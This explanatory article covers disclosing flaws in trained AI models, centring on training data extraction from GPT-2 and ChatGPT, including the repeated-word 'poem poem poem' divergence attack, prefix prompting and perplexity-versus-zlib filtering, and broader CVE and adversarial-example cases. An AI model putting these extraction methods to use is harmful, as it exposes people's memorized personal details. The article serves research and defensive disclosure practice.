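# Disclosing flaws in trained AI models as vulnerabilities: the case of training data extraction

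## Flaws in a trained model and how security flaws are disclosed

Training data extraction means getting an AI language model to output text that it memorized during training. The text may be a software licence that appears on thousands of websites, or it may be somebody's phone number. The leak comes from the trained model itself and can happen even when the surrounding software works as intended.

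In the best-documented case, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that asking OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it emit memorized text. They delayed publication for 90 days so that OpenAI could act. They took this waiting period from the software industry, whose customs for reporting flaws developed around code. Those customs only partly fit trained models, which are a different sort of object.

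### From tokens to a chatbot

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The model's weights, typically billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a vast body of text, much of it from the public web. Developers do not write the weights by hand, and they cannot look up a sentence in them as they could in a text file.

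This first round of training yields a base model, which can only continue text. Given the opening of a news story, it writes more of the story. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, answer like an assistant and refuse some requests. This later training is called alignment, though the word has wider meanings elsewhere. Alignment also changes the weights, but Nasr and colleagues found that text memorized in the first round mostly remains afterward. They attribute this to the length of the first round, which often lasts orders of magnitude longer.

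In the last stage, a vendor turns the aligned model into a product. The vendor puts it behind a website or a programming interface, adds filters and account controls, and often connects it to a search engine or a company's files. The vendor also wraps each message in a fixed chat format. A user can paste half a sentence into a base model and have the model complete it. The chat format prevents users from doing this directly, because the model always starts a new reply as the assistant.

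A production model is one that the public reaches through such a product or interface. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer cannot recall or patch the copies that other people already have.

### One leaked address, three places to fix it

A stranger could get hold of an employee's private email address in at least three ways, and each requires a different fix.

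The employer may have left an online storage folder containing a staff list open to the internet. In that case, no AI is involved, and closing the folder to the public stops the leak.

The employer might instead run a chatbot that can search internal documents, including the staff list. When the stranger asks who works in accounts, the chatbot retrieves the list and includes the address in its reply. The employer can fix this by removing the list from the search index or by limiting each search to documents that the person asking has permission to read. The model doesn't need to change, because the address was never in its weights.

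In the remaining case, the address was on a public web page that the model's developer collected for training, and the model memorized it. The address is now in the model's weights, so there is no file to delete, and taking down the web page doesn't remove it. The vendor can filter out replies that contain email addresses or train the model to refuse such requests. Either step may block a particular way of asking, but the address stays in the weights. Removing it means changing the weights, either by retraining without the page or by trying to train the address out. If the model is open-weight, this fix helps only people who switch to the new copy.

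The open folder and the searchable staff list are application-level flaws, meaning weaknesses in the software, settings or connected data around a model. The memorized address is a model-level flaw, a weakness in the trained weights or learned behaviour, and is present in every copy of the model. A chatbot can give the same reply whether it retrieved an address or memorized it, so the person who reports the leak may be unable to tell which kind of flaw caused it. The employer can repair the search index itself, but only someone able to retrain the model can repair the weights.

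### Two definitions of memorization

A model has memorized training text when its weights store specific passages in a form the model can reproduce. Nasr and colleagues got GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with about six billion weights, to emit nearly a gigabyte of its training text. The model compresses to a few gigabytes, so they estimate that verbatim training text takes up roughly 10% of its capacity.

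They count an output as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row match the training data exactly. They chose that number after checking news articles written after the largest public training sets were created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that length to make a coincidental match very unlikely.

In the two formal definitions below, Gen is the procedure that turns a prompt into the model's output, and x is a string in the training set.

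- x is *extractably memorized* if someone without access to the training set can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- x is *discoverably memorized* if Gen(p) = x when p is the true prefix, the text that comes just before x in the training set.

A web page might contain the words "for press enquiries, write to our spokeswoman at", followed by an address and other contact details. If prompting the model with those exact words makes it produce the details, they are discoverably memorized. If someone who has never seen the page gets the model to produce them with a different prompt, even a nonsensical one, they are extractably memorized.

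A model can memorize far more training text than an outsider can extract and verify. The outsider has to guess at prompts, and then recognise training text among everything else the model writes. Earlier researchers who prompted models with about 50 tokens of true prefix found that many had discoverably memorized around 1% of their training data, while an attack on OpenAI's older model GPT-2 had verifiably recovered about 0.00001%. Much of that gap existed because outputs were hard to check. Nasr and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on models with public training sets, using random five-token snippets of Wikipedia as prompts. They could look up every output automatically, and they found far more memorized text than anyone had confirmed by hand.

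Even so, several hundred billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo 6B contained only 1,799 of the 5,010 sequences known to be discoverably memorized, a little over a third. The attack also extracted 618 sequences that the test with true prefixes had missed. The researchers suspect the test missed them because it considered only the continuation built from the model's most likely token at each step. So neither set of memorized sequences contains the other, although researchers often treat discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what an attack can extract.

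Alignment can make the comparison misleading. The team took the 1,000 longest strings already extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model the true beginning of each, and asked for the final 50 tokens. The chat model completed 3.5% of them. A related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, but not to hold a conversation, completed 75%. The chat model had evidently memorized these strings, because it had produced every one of them under a different prompt. A tester who prompted it only with true beginnings would have missed nearly all of them.

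This matters for disclosure because outsiders and vendors have different evidence. Usually only the vendor has the training set, so only the vendor can test for discoverable memorization at will. An outsider who reports extracted text has to persuade the vendor that it came from the training data.

### How an outsider reports a flaw

The usual procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the two agree on when to make the flaw public. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, is a standard account of the process. It can also involve other companies that build on the faulty component, organisations that mediate between the parties, and the people who run or use the product. The process normally ends with a fix or advice on reducing the harm, along with a public record.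 CERT/CC describes the aim as reducing the advantage attackers have before a flaw is fixed.

Some people still speak of "responsible" disclosure, but CERT/CC avoids the word because the parties cannot agree on what it means. Vendors think it is irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch exists, while finders think it is irresponsible to leave a known flaw unpatched. CERT/CC also applies the procedure to flaws in online services, which the operator can repair in place, though it notes that the public hears about these less often. A chatbot that runs on its vendor's servers is one such service.

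People who find a security flaw commonly wait 90 days before publishing it. That deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including that of other companies. The team gave its reasons in a policy explainer that it has since updated (Project Zero, 2019). Its researchers had let vendors choose the timetable for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and some reported flaws were never fixed. Growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws also showed that slow repairs were dangerous. The deadline gave vendors a reason to fix flaws faster.

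According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), Project Zero added a 14-day grace period to its 90-day deadline after a controversy over Apple and Microsoft flaws that it had published when the deadline passed. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor ships a patch in time, Project Zero waits 30 days after the patch before publishing the technical details, so it publishes the details of a flaw patched on day 47 on day 77. Without a patch or a grace period, it publishes them on day 90. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days instead of 90.

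Vendors have mostly met Project Zero's 90-day deadline. By late July 2025, the team had recorded 2,131 flaws under that deadline and had published only 95 of them without a patch. Hardware flaws are difficult to fix because a chip can't easily be altered after it is sold, which perhaps makes them the closest precedent for flaws in a model. Project Zero applies the same deadline to hardware, but it allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processors. When a vendor declines to fix something, the team publishes the details and treats the report as an ordinary bug.

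The team defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that a typical report covers one link in a longer chain of attack, so a criminal would need substantial further work to use it, and anyone capable of that work could find another flaw. It grants that some attackers wait for flaws that need little extra effort. An attack made by typing one sentence into a chat window is surely of that sort, so this part of the case for deadlines looks weaker for chatbots than for operating systems. The argument that deadlines give vendors a reason to hurry applies better to chatbots, provided that the vendors have something they can fix.

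Some organisations also pay outsiders for reporting flaws, through programmes called bug bounties. CyberScoop reports that the US Defense Department has launched one. Each programme publishes a scope, and a finder whose report falls outside it may not be paid.

### Identifiers, weakness types and scores

Once a flaw is public, people refer to it using three systems with confusingly similar names. One such flaw would be an administrator's password written into the source code of a router before it leaves the factory.

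CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives the flaw in that router its own public identifier, made up of a year and a number, as in CVE-2016-7613, so the manufacturer and its customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a catalogue of types of mistake. The router's mistake is CWE-798, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", which MITRE's *New to CWE* uses to introduce the catalogue. The entry also lists real products with the same weakness. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a type of mistake gets a CWE number, while a particular flaw in a particular product gets a CVE number.

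CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, and its recent versions class scores of 9.0 and above as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS is not a measure of risk. For example, a severe flaw in a router that nobody uses would still score high.

These arrangements share assumptions so natural for software that people seldom state them. The product has clear boundaries, so everyone can tell what has the flaw, and it has a version number. Someone else who follows the same steps will see the same fault. The flaw can be fixed, and a later version will no longer have it.

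The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, include several of these. A record must identify at least one affected product, using details such as the supplier, name and version, and should list the fixed versions. When it is unclear whether a report describes one vulnerability or two, the organisation assigning identifiers should consider whether each could be fixed independently. But a vulnerability should get an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a patch does not by itself disqualify a model-level flaw. Flaws in services that run only on a vendor's servers can have identifiers too.

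Still, none of the assumptions fits such a flaw well. Many products may use the same weights, each with different filters. A vendor can change a hosted model without its users installing anything. Because software often picks tokens partly at random, a prompt that leaks an address on one attempt may not do so on the next. A vendor that blocks one way of asking stops an exploit, a particular way of using the vulnerability, but the memorized text remains in the model.

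Anyone who finds a flaw of this kind therefore needs to know whether the vendor's reporting policy covers it, what the vendor can fix without retraining the model, and how the flaw will be recorded so that people who use the same model elsewhere can learn of it.

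## 2019 to 2022: the first model flaws reported as vulnerabilities

Security researchers ran into these problems with a spam filter in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The security company Proofpoint sells an email filter that uses a machine learning model to score incoming messages. Two researchers showed that an outsider could build a working copy of that model. The weakness they used has the CVE identifier CVE-2019-20634.

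### A copied spam filter and a fooled phone

Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into each email's headers, the lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released code that used those scores to build a "copy-cat" of the model. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI, sets out the steps. Pearce and Landers sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. They chose one score, which usually ran from 1 to 999 with higher numbers for safer messages, and trained a neural network to predict it from the words in an email. They could then study the copy offline. Words such as "calculation" and "asset" went with good scores, and "software" and "unsub" with bad ones. They used what they had learned to write malicious emails that got better scores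 from the real filter.

Outsiders could see the scores in the headers of bounced mail. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the filter might pass a message sent to a nonexistent address on to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender with the headers included.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, dates from 30 March 2020. Its description says that an attacker can collect scores from the headers, build a copy of the model and use it to craft emails that score well, but it doesn't say which part of the product is defective. The fields for vendor, product, version and type of weakness contain only "n/a". NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the matching entry in the NVD, assigns the weakness type "Incorrect Comparison". That type is meant for code that compares two things wrongly, and it seems to fit neither the scores nor the model. The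 severity rating is 3.7 out of 10, based only on a small loss of confidentiality, so it covers the leaked scores but not any spam that gets through as a result.

Proofpoint's remedies also dealt with the leak. It told customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses and said they could stop adding the scores to headers. Neither step changes the model, so Proofpoint addressed an application-level flaw. Hiding the scores makes it harder to find the words that sway the model, but those words would still sway it. Proofpoint accepted that every version of the filter was affected, and the severity code in its advisory marks the remedy as a temporary fix.

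The attack's effect is less clear. According to MITRE's catalogue, the crafted emails bypassed the filter. Proofpoint replied that the copied score was an interim one that the product did not use directly to block spam. It also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers had a newer engine that scored mail separately for each recipient.

A flaw in Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner's face, is a better early example of a model flaw. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) credits a researcher at Ant Financial with finding that a 3D model of the owner's face might unlock the phone. Apple says it fixed this "by improving Face ID machine learning models". The flaw received the identifier CVE-2019-8760. *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it as an authentication weakness of medium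 severity (6.8) that iOS 13 fixed. Apple has not explained what it changed, but the usual procedure worked because Apple controlled the model and could ship a better one in a numbered software update.

### A notice about every classifier of one kind

CERT/CC published a much broader warning on 19 March 2020, under its own identifier, VU#425163. It concerns classifiers, which are models that assign a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or a name to a face. Developers usually train them by gradient descent, which measures how wrong the model's answers are and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

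According to CERT/CC, an attacker who can influence the input can always fool a neural network trained this way, given enough effort. Write f(x) for the label that the trained network gives to an input x. The attacker looks for a second input x′ such that

|x − x′| < ε, but f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where ε is a limit on how far the two inputs may differ, and can be very small. The attacker can also choose the wrong label. In the note's examples, researchers made speech recognition software transcribe a recording as words of their choosing, and fooled facial recognition with patterned glasses frames. In March 2019 others put stickers on a closed road course and made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes. The attacks that CERT/CC knew of took between seconds and weeks of ordinary computing time.

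The note lists no affected products, and CERT/CC notified no vendors because the warning was generic. CERT/CC also remarked that vendors seldom disclose which algorithms they use. It knew of no specific practical solution. Its main advice was adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately altered examples to the training data to make attacks harder, though still possible. It also recommended ordinary layers of protection around the model, and warned that some other proposed defences, such as processing inputs before they reach the model, fail once the attacker knows about them.

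Three of the four people who wrote the note then helped write a paper on whether such a flaw should have a CVE identifier. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) concluded that VU#425163 seemed to qualify under the CVE rules of the time. Those rules counted a violation of a product's security policy as a vulnerability, and a classifier's acceptable error rate could serve as such a policy. When a flaw lay in a shared specification that nobody could use securely, the rules called for a single identifier to cover every product that used it. Nobody knew a secure way to train a classifier by gradient descent. CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the cryptographic algorithm MD5, was a precedent.

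The practical argument for giving model flaws CVE identifiers was that security teams organise their work around them. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the NVD, which lists only flaws with a CVE identifier. Machine learning researchers had known for years that classifiers could be fooled, but the people running the systems often did not know.

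Even so, many of CERT/CC's own analysts thought the flaw belonged in the CWE catalogue of weakness types, which already had a similar entry. No vendor could take responsibility for the flaw because nobody owns gradient descent, and some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, but staff could not fix this flaw.

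The flaw was also hard to score, because CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case and an algorithm can be used in almost anything. Spring and colleagues assumed that an attacker working over a network could make a car crash without logging in or getting help from the user, which gave the maximum score of 10.0. CERT/CC's published note has blank scoring fields and a total of 0. The researchers suspected that CVSS was at fault, because people had already complained that it did not suit medical devices or robots.

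They also considered giving identifiers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two widely used person-detection programs. A trained model has a version and may stay in circulation for years, so a warning about it can be specific. For example, a site that relies on such a detector could switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern that works in infrared is harder to make than a printed shirt.

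The drawback was that every new model would come with open CVEs, because an attacker who knew a model's defences could fool any model that existed at the time. The paper estimated that this would add at most several hundred identifiers a year to the roughly 20,000 the CVE system was already issuing. But it warned that researchers might stop sharing models if they thought an identifier would count against them.

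Spring and colleagues made no recommendation. The analysts seem to have had the better argument about whole training methods, since an identifier is most useful when people can use it to find which product to check or replace. Their objection is much weaker for a particular model with a name and a version.

The paper also predicted that machine learning researchers and security specialists would clash over when to disclose attacks. Machine learning researchers generally published attacks without warning anyone first, a custom the paper calls "zero notification", while security specialists expected the vendor to get time to respond. A year later, *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) suggested to policymakers that the security world's disclosure practices could help with attacks on AI.

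### Recovering training text from GPT-2

By then, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had shown in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a language model could leak its training text. They attacked GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion weights in its largest version. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team argued that GPT-2 had memorized particular passages even though, on average, it predicted new text almost as well as text it had seen in training. Many people had assumed from this average that such a model would memorize little.

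In their first attempt, they gave GPT-2 no prompt beyond the marker that begins a text, and generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each. They ranked the samples by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A memorized passage should have low perplexity, because the model gives each next token a high probability. The method found memorized text, but most of it was material like the MIT software licence, which appears online thousands of times. It also ranked a lot of junk highly, such as repetitions of "I love you", because GPT-2 gave those tokens high probabilities too.

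The team changed both steps of the attack, generating text and filtering it. To make the output more varied, they prompted GPT-2 with snippets of 5 to 10 tokens from web pages they had collected themselves. To filter out junk, they compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of how predictable the text was, such as how well it compressed with zlib, an ordinary file compression program. Repeated phrases are predictable by both measures. A random string of letters and digits compresses badly, so if GPT-2 can still predict it, the string was probably in its training data.

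The researchers tried three ways of generating text and six ways of ranking it, and took 100 samples from each of the 18 combinations. One of four authors checked each of these 1,800 candidates by searching for it on Google. OpenAI then compared the candidates with the training set, and the comparison confirmed 604 of them, about a third, as memorized. With web prompts and the zlib ranking, 67 of the 100 samples were memorized, compared with 9 of 100 from the original method.

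The team found these 604 sequences by inspecting only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples it had generated. Nasr and colleagues later put the verifiably recovered share of the training set at about 0.00001%.

Most of the recovered text was harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and forum posts. But 16 sequences contained contact details of private individuals, and one gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. To measure how rare a memorized text was, the researchers called a string *k-eidetic memorized* if they could extract it and it appeared in at most k training documents. Several strings had k = 1, including a random 87-character sequence that occurred ten times, all on the same page. GPT-2 also reproduced some text whose owners had since taken it off the web.

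These leaks would have been awkward to report as ordinary bugs because they were hard to reproduce with the original prompts. The web prompts had produced 273 of the memorized sequences, but none came back reliably when the researchers reused the same short prompt, so a vendor who tried it once might well have seen nothing wrong. Nearly all of the sequences did come back reliably when the prompt contained all the text before the memorized part.

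Two of the twelve authors worked at OpenAI, which searched the training data on the team's behalf. The researchers disclosed their findings to OpenAI, masked personal details in the paper, and got permission from the person whose contact details appeared in their main example. They compared publication to responsible disclosure, which also causes some harm, and judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the harm. They released the code for the attack and acknowledged that they could not hope to warn everyone who trained large models.

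The paper calls the leak a vulnerability, but there were good reasons to treat it as a research finding. The researchers had chosen GPT-2 because anyone could download it and because its training text came from the public web, so the attack exposed nothing secret. Since people had already downloaded the model, OpenAI could not patch their copies. Leaks could also occur without an attacker. The researchers found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to demonstrate its next model, GPT-3.

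Most of the remedies the researchers proposed were for people training future models. Developers could remove repeated text from the training data, or use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the weights but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. Google's announcement of the work, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020), called on the research community to find ways to reduce such risks. *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number* (2021), the team's popular account, republished by AIhub, treats memorization as a problem for regulators too, because it can involve personal information and copyright. When researchers extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI could change the service because the model was running on its own servers.

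## Summer 2023: how repeating a word made ChatGPT emit training data

Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT was the least private model they had studied, but only after they changed the prompt. They had first run an automated form of the GPT-2 attack on a wide range of language models. ChatGPT leaked almost nothing under that attack, which made it look safer than any model with public weights.

### Why the older attack found so little

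The researchers prompted each model with short random snippets of Wikipedia, and for most models they collected a billion tokens of output. They then measured the share of those tokens that fell within a run of at least 50 tokens that also appeared verbatim in a large collection of web text. For most models, the share was between 0.1% and 1%. The lowest, 0.031%, came from a small version of the open-weight model OPT.

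OpenAI offered two related models through its programming interface. The team's figures for ChatGPT describe gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model. The other model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, followed instructions but did not hold conversations, so it would still continue a piece of text. About 0.85% of its output was memorized, near the top of the range.

The chat format rules out such prompts, so the researchers asked the chat model to copy each snippet and continue it. In the published example, the model copied the tokens, then asked how it could help. When they gave it the opening of a memorized passage about the BBC and asked for the rest, it replied that the user had not provided complete information about staff numbers. They repeated the experiment with thousands of prompts and collected 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of these were part of memorized sequences, about a fortieth of the instruct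 model's share.

The chat model might have memorized very little, or it might have memorized a lot that these prompts could not bring out. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the conference version of the same work, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) explain why they doubted the first possibility. Larger models tend to memorize more, and a model that performed so well was unlikely to be much smaller than the open models. The instruct model, presumably about the same size, also leaked training data freely. So they suspected that alignment was keeping memorized text out of the chat model's replies.

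### Repeating a word until the model stops

Milad Nasr accidentally found a way around ChatGPT's alignment on 11 July 2023. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's account for general readers, he was working on an attack for an unrelated paper when ChatGPT responded very strangely to a prompt containing "poem poem poem".

The team settled on a prompt with an instruction to repeat a word forever, followed by 50 copies of the word. In their main example, ChatGPT repeated "poem" several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text, which was somebody's email signature, including contact details.

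Nasr and colleagues call this break divergence. A reply is divergent if the model first performs a repetitive task correctly, then departs from it but continues to write. Refusals do not count, nor do replies that repeat the word until they reach the length limit. The prompt did not need the word "forever", because the model often diverged after fewer than 200 repetitions. In later versions of the attack, described in Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, an attacker could put the repetitions in the prompt, ask the model to produce them, or do both.

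Most divergent text was not memorized, and much of it was nonsense. In one transcript, the model repeats "book" and then drifts into what reads like a series of book reviews. One describes a heroine torn between a man named Fowler and "a soldier named Fowler". The same transcript contains a long, accurate list of a children's author's works that also appears in public training data. The output mixed memorized passages with newly generated text and did not mark which was which.

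The team tested many single-token words, and "company" produced memorized text 164 times as often as "know". Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less memorized text even when it did diverge. Words made of several tokens never worked in these experiments. The model either kept repeating them correctly or replied that doing so would not be productive. Later attacks got around that limit.

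### Checking the output against nine terabytes of text

Nasr's team did not realise that some of this text came from the training data until 31 July, when they found that long stretches of ChatGPT's output also appeared in The Pile, a public training set they had used in earlier work. In early August, other people independently discovered the same odd behaviour and posted about it, but did not realise that the output contained training data.

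OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team built a substitute from four public collections: The Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). After they removed duplicate documents, it contained about nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web.

Reading through nine terabytes for every output would have taken far too long. The researchers used a suffix array, an index that makes it possible to find any string quickly. A suffix is whatever remains of a text from a given position to the end. The word "banana" has six, and a suffix array lists their starting positions in the alphabetical order of the suffixes:

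| Order | Suffix | Starting position (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 |
| 2 | ana | 3 |
| 3 | anana | 1 |
| 4 | banana | 0 |
| 5 | na | 4 |
| 6 | nana | 2 |

The array is the right-hand column: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. Any string that occurs in "banana" is the beginning of one of these suffixes. To look for "nan", a program starts near the middle of the list, at "anana". Since "nan" comes later in the alphabet, the program can ignore "anana" and everything before it. It next tries "na", which is still too early, and then "nana", which begins with "nan", so the string occurs in "banana", starting at position 2.

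Each comparison rules out about half of the remaining list, so the number of steps grows very slowly with the length of the text. A list with nine trillion entries would need only about 43 comparisons. The index for the full corpus, however, took up 45 terabytes, and the team had to split it into 32 parts and load them into memory one at a time. Building the index and running all the searches took three weeks on one large machine.

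The team counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 38 words, which was twice the longest overlap they had found by chance. Short matches prove little because they can be phrases anyone might write, such as "I mean, it was dark, but", which appears in both the "book" transcript and the corpus. The team also ignored matches with too little variety, such as 50 spaces in a row. When they tried other thresholds, the totals changed, but the overall trends, including which models leaked more, stayed much the same.

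A match shows only that the text was in a public corpus, not that OpenAI trained on it. But the corpus consists of text that was online before ChatGPT existed, and it is hard to see how a model could produce 38 consecutive words of it without having trained on them, especially when they include random characters in a web address. The method is much more likely to miss memorized text than to wrongly label text as memorized. It cannot detect text that OpenAI licensed privately or collected from pages outside the corpus, and it misses passages that the model reproduced with small changes.

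To see how much their automatic check missed, the researchers took 494 outputs and searched for them on Google by hand, 50 tokens at a time. They found 150 of them on the web, but only 70 had turned up in the corpus. Some of the difference may arise because the manual search also accepted nearly identical text. Even so, the result suggests that the automatic counts are too low, perhaps by half.

### What $200 of queries recovered

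Under the repeated-word attack, ChatGPT emitted memorized text about 150 times as often as it had with the older prompts. Memorized text made up around 3% of its output. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* reports a share above 5% for the most effective configuration. The increase was so large partly because the starting rate was low. The rate under the attack was about three times that of the instruct model under ordinary prompts.

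The team spent $200 on queries. They reported more than 10,000 unique memorized examples in the 2023 paper and 27,171 in the conference version. The figures are compatible, since the conference version gives both. It counts nearly identical sequences as one example, so slightly different copies of a passage do not inflate the total. By either count, each example cost about two cents or less.

Most of the recovered strings were short, but several hundred ran to more than 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000. The researchers found whole poems, including "The Raven", along with paragraphs from novels, the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, fragments of JavaScript and a bitcoin address. The repeated word sometimes influenced the subject, so "book" and "poem" tended to produce literature. In a few cases the model merged two memorized texts, such as two common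 software licences.

Personal information was common in the outputs. Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 outputs for names, addresses, phone numbers, birthdays and similar details, using search patterns and a language model. They then looked up each candidate in the corpus, because a language model can invent a plausible phone number. They confirmed memorized personal details in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain such details, 85.8% did.

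The conference version gives a lower figure for a narrower measure. An automatic tool detected a phone number or an email address in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5%. Both percentages apply to text that the attack produced, not to ordinary ChatGPT replies. Some of the details may have belonged to businesses that wanted people to find them, but the team did recover personal information about dozens of individuals.

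An attacker had little control over the output. They could not use the prompt to request a particular person's address, and over 93% of the memorized strings appeared only once. An attacker without the nine-terabyte corpus would also have had trouble telling real leaks from invented text. The researchers tried the test from the GPT-2 work, which compares a model's perplexity on a text with how well the text compresses. Only a little over 30% of the outputs it selected were memorized, even by the more generous standard of a manual web search, though the researchers describe the results as highly accurate. That would be enough for someone who could easily check the results, for example by emailing the addresses, but the test is far from a reliable filter.

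All these measurements come from versions of gpt-3.5-turbo that OpenAI ran in 2023. The repeated-word attack did not work on GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model at the time, and OpenAI later blocked it on gpt-3.5-turbo. Fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples) later provided another way to extract training data from both models. The 2023 figures therefore do not show how much training data a vendor's current models would leak.

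### Estimating how much the model had memorized

The most widely quoted figure from this work, a gigabyte of extractable training data, is an estimate. The researchers recovered several megabytes with $200 of queries, then used ecologists' methods for counting unseen animals to estimate how much more could be extracted.

The number of strings a model has memorized can be estimated in the same way as the number of fish in a lake. Someone catches and marks N fish, releases them, and later catches K more, of which L already have marks. The estimate for the whole lake is NK/L. Marking 100 fish and then finding 10 marked ones in a catch of 50 gives an estimate of 500. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. But a model is far more likely to emit some memorized strings than others, so the method greatly underestimates how many it has memorized.

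The team turned to an estimator developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which allows for such differences. In its simplest form, it predicts the chance that the next catch will be something new:

P(new) ≈ n₁ / n,

where n is the number of catches so far and n₁ is the number of different things caught exactly once. If most strings have appeared only once, as they had with ChatGPT, the next one will probably be new as well. By repeating a refined version of this calculation, the researchers simulated what further queries would produce. The result was a lower bound of 1.5 million different memorized sequences of 50 tokens.

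They did not trust this number. When they tried the same method on GPT-Neo 6B, the open model they could extract as much from as they liked, it underestimated the total until they had about 500 million memorized examples. They had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

The researchers arrived at the gigabyte estimate by comparing ChatGPT with GPT-Neo 6B. ChatGPT had been producing new memorized strings faster than any public model they studied. If its rate slowed roughly as GPT-Neo 6B's did, it would eventually emit hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. They expected the real total to be higher. But the calculation extrapolates several hundredfold from a small sample, using the behaviour of a different model whose size and training may have had little in common with ChatGPT's. The evidence that ChatGPT had memorized far more than the attack extracted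 is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

### How alignment hid the memorized text

ChatGPT would probably have passed the usual tests for memorization. Random prompts produced a leak rate of 0.02%, and the test for discoverable memorization detected only 3.5% of the 1,000 extracted strings in the chat model, compared with 75% in the instruct model.

Counting endings with small errors as correct added only 4 percentage points to the chat model's share of correct endings and raised the instruct model's share to 84%. These percentages are not estimates of how much of its training data either model had memorized, because the researchers chose strings that the chat model was known to have produced.

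The instruct model had memorized the same passages as ChatGPT, although OpenAI had probably used different data in the later training of the two models. The passages therefore most likely came from the first round of training, on web text. If so, alignment left them in the weights and only made the model less likely to output them.

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison, since their developers often release both the base model and the aligned one. In the conference version of their work, Nasr and colleagues gave 1,000 random prompts to the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, each with 70 billion weights. Memorized runs made up 4.11% of the base model's output and none of the chat model's. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found the same pattern in a later and much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, using copyrighted books. The base model reproduced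 a great deal of their text, while the aligned version reproduced hardly any. Liu and colleagues then recovered most of the memorized text by training the aligned model further on novels by a single author, Haruki Murakami, so alignment must have left it in the weights.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* argues that developers should test base models as well as finished products. The paper also raises an objection, which is that a leak in the base model may not matter if the public can never reach that model. Similarly, a base model trained on the internet can write hate speech, but nobody would treat that as a flaw in the chatbot, because alignment exists to prevent it.

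The objection is weaker for memorization. Alignment can fail on prompts that nobody has thought to include in a test of the finished product. ChatGPT had a hundred million weekly users in 2023, and as far as the researchers knew, none had noticed that it could emit training data so often. Testing the base model would at least have shown how much memorized data there was to protect. Outsiders could not run that test because OpenAI had not released the base model.

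### Why repetition might release memorized text

Nasr and colleagues offered three possible reasons why ChatGPT was so vulnerable, and described them as speculation.

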